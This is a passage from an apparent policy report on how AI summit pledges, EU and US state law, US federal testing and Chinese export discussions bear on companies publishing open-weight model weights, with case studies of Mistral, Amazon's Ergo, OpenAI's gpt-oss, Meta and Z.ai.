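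The company's comparison with its rivals is a more useful, though rough, test of the pledge. Moonshot's Kimi K3 refused 94% of the requests. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 refused 87% and Google's Gemma 84%, although both companies signed in Seoul. DeepSeek's model refused only 51%. Signing doesn't predict these refusal rates well, but the evidence isn't conclusive because it covers only five developers and comes from one competitor's measurements.

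Mistral could also argue that the release added little risk. On an outside index of cyber skills that the company cites, Large 4 scored 51%, while two Chinese open-weight models scored 56% and 57%. Outsiders can't know which test result would have made Mistral keep the weights private, because the company had published no safety framework by June 2026.

### Amazon's Ergo

Amazon published the weights of Ergo, its first large open-weight model built from scratch, on 1 December 2026. *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads* (Gillin, 2026) reports that anyone may run, modify and redistribute the model free of charge, subject to an acceptable use policy.

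Of these developers, Amazon has most plainly linked its own safety work to a summit. Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026), who work for Amazon, write that the company published its safety framework "as part of the Paris AI summit". They used the framework to evaluate Nova 2.0 Lite, a closed model, for severe risks, including weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. Ergo is harder to evaluate convincingly under the framework because the evaluation would also have to cover retrained copies.

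Whether the Seoul pledge covers Ergo at all depends on whether it is a frontier model. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* also concentrates on risks that are unique to frontier models. In its announcement, Amazon (2026) calls Ergo a "frontier open-weights model", and the company's test results support either answer:

| Test | Ergo | Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | GPT-6 Astra (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|
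| DeepSWE, a public coding test | 74.2 | 71.3 | 71.2 |
| Amazon's own software engineering test | 65.4 | 85.3 | 80.8 |
| Terminal-Bench Science, a public science test | 21.3 | 61.2 | 67.9 |

In the first row, Ergo "matches or exceeds" two of the leading models, but in the last it is far behind them. Peter DeSantis, an Amazon executive, said Ergo was close to the latest closed models but "not quite as good". The pledge doesn't specify which abilities count, so a developer can advertise a model as "frontier" and still argue that it falls outside the pledge. There is no evidence that Amazon has done this.

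### The release that OpenAI delayed

The clearest known case of a company holding back weights for safety reasons is from July 2025, when Sam Altman announced a delay just before OpenAI was due to publish its first open-weight language models in years. He wrote on social media that the company needed time for more safety tests, and that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". OpenAI published the models, called gpt-oss, in early August.

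OpenAI's staff tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could by training it on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser, and on hacking exercises. According to OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), the altered model still did worse than o3, a closed model that the company had rated below its "High" threshold. It was at most slightly better at biology than the open-weight models already available. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the model.

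Altman said OpenAI delayed because publication is irreversible, and he did not mention the Seoul pledge. OpenAI had already adopted its framework before the Seoul summit. The pledge may have helped keep such testing in place, but it probably didn't cause the delay. No developer appears to have publicly credited a summit text with delaying, changing or stopping an open-weight release. That is weaker evidence than it seems that the texts had no effect, because companies rarely announce the models they decide not to publish.

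Meta had one of the firmest written rules. Under the framework it published in February 2025, it would not release a model that gave significant help towards a catastrophic attack, and it would stop developing one that would "uniquely enable" such an attack. The word "uniquely" makes the second commitment depend on marginal risk, since a model that only matched a rival's would not uniquely enable an attack. When Meta published the weights of Llama 4 two months later, it reported that its tests had found no plausible route to catastrophic cyber harm, so the rule did not stop the release.

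Nvidia, which joined the pledge later, grades its models by risk and requires an "independent committee" to approve those in the highest-risk grade. Its example of such a committee is its own AI ethics committee, so the members may be independent of the product team but not of the company.

### Z.ai and the moving frontier

Z.ai is the most troubling case for the pledge. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China reported, after a joint investigation of Chinese models, that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits without human help, at about the level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview had been considered too dangerous for general release.

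The comparison with Mythos Preview comes from an American developer that may well compete with Z.ai and is not named in the committees' foreword. But NIST also found Z.ai's model to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far. The committees say anyone can remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

Z.ai promised in Seoul not to deploy a model whose risks it couldn't keep below its thresholds. It had published no thresholds by June 2026, so outsiders can't show that this release broke the promise. Z.ai could also argue that the pledge did not apply, because the leading American developers had moved on to stronger models by September. The pledge would then have stopped covering these abilities between April, when only a closed model had them, and September, when anyone could download them.

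In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The committees also cite public reports that the attacker used an open-source hacking tool that ran at least partly on a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek also offers its models online, so the attack may have been possible without the published weights.

In its paper on the R1 model, which *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek acknowledged that further training could compromise a public model's safety protections. The company had published R1's weights eight months earlier.

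### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act has lighter rules for most open models. A developer that publishes a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence does not have to write technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data.

Under guidelines the European Commission published in 2025, a developer loses the exemption if its licence forbids commercial use or makes large users ask for separate permission. The second condition matters for some Chinese models, because the House committees report that their new licences require certain large commercial users to negotiate their own agreements. Mistral's custom licence for Large 4 would also need checking against both conditions.

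The exemption does not apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the Commission, test the model, try to break its safeguards, reduce the risks it finds, and report serious incidents. According to the Act's preamble, early notice is especially valuable for open models because compliance becomes harder once the weights are public.

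Large 4 probably falls under these stricter rules. Franzen reports that Mistral trained it for roughly two months on 4,000 Nvidia chips. If each chip averaged 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is plausible for this generation, training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations (4,000 chips × 5.2 million seconds × 10¹⁵), twice the EU's figure. Under the EU's code of practice, which Mistral has signed, a company must also give the AI Office a safety report on such a model by the time the model goes on the market. These rules give Mistral a more concrete reason to test than the Seoul pledge does, though the company's motives for its three weeks of testing aren't public.

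Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can evaluate a model, require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A recall can't remove copies that people have already downloaded, so the Commission's main influence over open weights is the threat of a fine for publishing a model without the required tests.

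A developer can also use its licence to exclude users in the EU. Meta's licence for Llama 4 withholds rights from individuals and companies based there. That may reduce Meta's legal exposure, but it does not stop anyone from copying the model into the EU.

### What American states require

The US states of New York, California and Illinois have written parts of the companies' voluntary promises into law. The details below come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) for New York and California, and from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) for Illinois.

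| State law | In force | Main duties of large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

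California's law has no exemption for open weights. It defines deployment to include making a model available to others for use, modification or copying, which clearly covers posting the weights. The companies had left open in Seoul whether posting weights counts as deployment. Under the law, a large developer must also follow the framework it has published. When it deploys a new frontier model, it must summarise its assessment of catastrophic risks and describe the role of outside evaluators. Companies promised much the same in Seoul, but nobody could penalise them for breaking that promise, whereas California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

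The threshold is the weak point of the state laws, which may well miss models that the European law covers. California's law covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. By the rough calculation above, Large 4 used about a fifth of California's figure. Ergo may also fall short of it. Ergo uses 55 billion of its parameters at a time, and a common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token, or unit of text. On that basis, the initial training of such a model would pass the EU's figure after about 30 trillion tokens and California's after about 300 trillion. Developers of large open-weight models have typically reported using tens of trillions. This is only a guide, because later rounds of training add to the total.

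None of the three states requires a developer to get approval before it publishes weights.

### The gap in Washington's testing

The federal government has left open models out of its main testing scheme. Under the executive order of June 2026, developers may give the government early access to their most capable models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in August that the framework for carrying out the order defines a "covered frontier model" as closed-source and states that it does not restrict open models once developers have released them.

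From a safety point of view this is backwards, since open-weight models are the ones most in need of a test before release.

One argument for the exemption is that the scheme is voluntary and foreign developers would have little reason to take part, so delaying American open models could push users towards Chinese ones. Kyle Chan of Brookings also suggested in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the administration feared a few closed American companies dominating AI more than it feared Chinese competition. Nvidia, which sells chips to people who run open models, had staff at the framework meetings, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

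Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told companies they might still extend the framework to open-weight models. Outsiders would find it hard to know if they had because, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*, the framework was still unpublished in mid-October. The White House also does not seem to regard open weights as a priority in their own right, since its August list of 15 critical technologies leaves them out, according to Stan (2026) in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*.

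Export controls are a poor way to restrain open-weight releases. In June 2026 the Commerce Department's directive to Anthropic could take two models offline because Anthropic controlled all access to them. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose this control once they publish the weights, so export controls work only at the right chokepoints. The Biden administration's last export rule on AI, which the Trump administration rescinded in May 2025, covered closed weights but not published ones.

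US officials worry more about where open models come from. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the three most used models in October on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, and a US government website has run on an Alibaba model. Officials have considered making companies disclose such use publicly, as well as wider trade restrictions and liability for firms that host Chinese models. Z.ai is already on the Commerce Department's Entity List, according to the House committees. The listing limits what American companies may sell to Z.ai, but anyone can still download the company's published weights.

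The House committees' first recommendation was to build an American alternative. They want Americans to use different open-weight models rather than fewer. Amazon released Ergo eleven days after the date on the committees' report. If American companies follow the recommendation, competition with China will increase the number of capable models that nobody can recall once released.

### Second thoughts in Beijing

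China asked at Bletchley for AI to be publicly available on open-source terms, and still promotes open models. The State Council has called for an open-source ecosystem with "international influence", according to the House committees. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) warns that the United States could lose the ability to set technical standards if China wins more of the world's users. That possibility gives Beijing a strong reason to let its companies keep publishing open models.

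Since June 2026, however, Chinese officials have discussed limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, both open and closed. The Ministry of Commerce has led the talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*, the options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China, but the government had not made a decision or published a rule. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) adds that the talks reportedly covered whether foreigners could download the companies' weights at all.

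FDD (2026), a hawkish Washington think tank, sees China's discussion of limiting foreign access to its advanced AI models as a sign that Beijing is worried about their cyber capabilities. *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (Nusca, 2026) mentions penalties for leaking or stealing the technology, which suggests that officials also want to protect a national asset. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, leaders of Chinese AI companies reported in July that they were under no government pressure to close their models, and President Xi again praised open source.

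A Chinese export rule would be compatible with everything China has endorsed at the summits. The Paris Statement favours open models only "in compliance with countries frameworks", and the New Delhi Declaration favours open-source applications only "where appropriate", wording that would also allow a decision to publish everything.

### Law, money and promises

Commercial interest has the most visible effect on which model weights companies release. Thorbecke (2026) reports that Alibaba has begun to close its most advanced models and charge for them, partly to offset its costs, and that ByteDance has always kept its models closed. No regulator or summit required either company to do this. The same motive leads other companies to publish. Amazon can charge for running Ergo on its cloud even though the model is free. Mistral's chief scientist, Guillaume Lample, said in *Why Mistral's 1T model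 is a hedge against lock-in* (Ortiz, 2026) that customers can build cyber defences on an open model without fearing that it will suddenly disappear.

Profit is an unreliable safeguard because it leads companies to withhold the models that earn the most. These are often the most capable models, and so perhaps the most dangerous, but companies withhold them for their earnings, not their danger. A company that is behind its rivals has a reason to release the weights of its best model, however capable it is, to win users.

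The law has the greatest potential to restrain open-weight releases. The June directive showed how quickly a government can stop a developer, but it concerned closed models and rested on a doubtful legal basis. The strongest legal restraint on open weights is the EU's AI Act, because it requires tests and backs that requirement with fines, whether or not the developer has signed a pledge. The Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months, so it is too early to judge their results, and collecting a fine from a Chinese company with little business in Europe could be difficult.

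The best evidence that the summit pledges had an effect is Amazon's framework, which the company links to the Paris summit. Others, including Meta, also published frameworks in time for that summit, and some of the same practices are now legal duties in Europe and California. The pledge may therefore have helped establish what a careful developer does before a release, but it looks much weaker as a direct restraint. Two signatories, Mistral and Z.ai, published very capable weights in 2026 without having published the thresholds they had promised. The largest cut in open-weight releases could yet come from a Chinese export rule outside the summit commitments.
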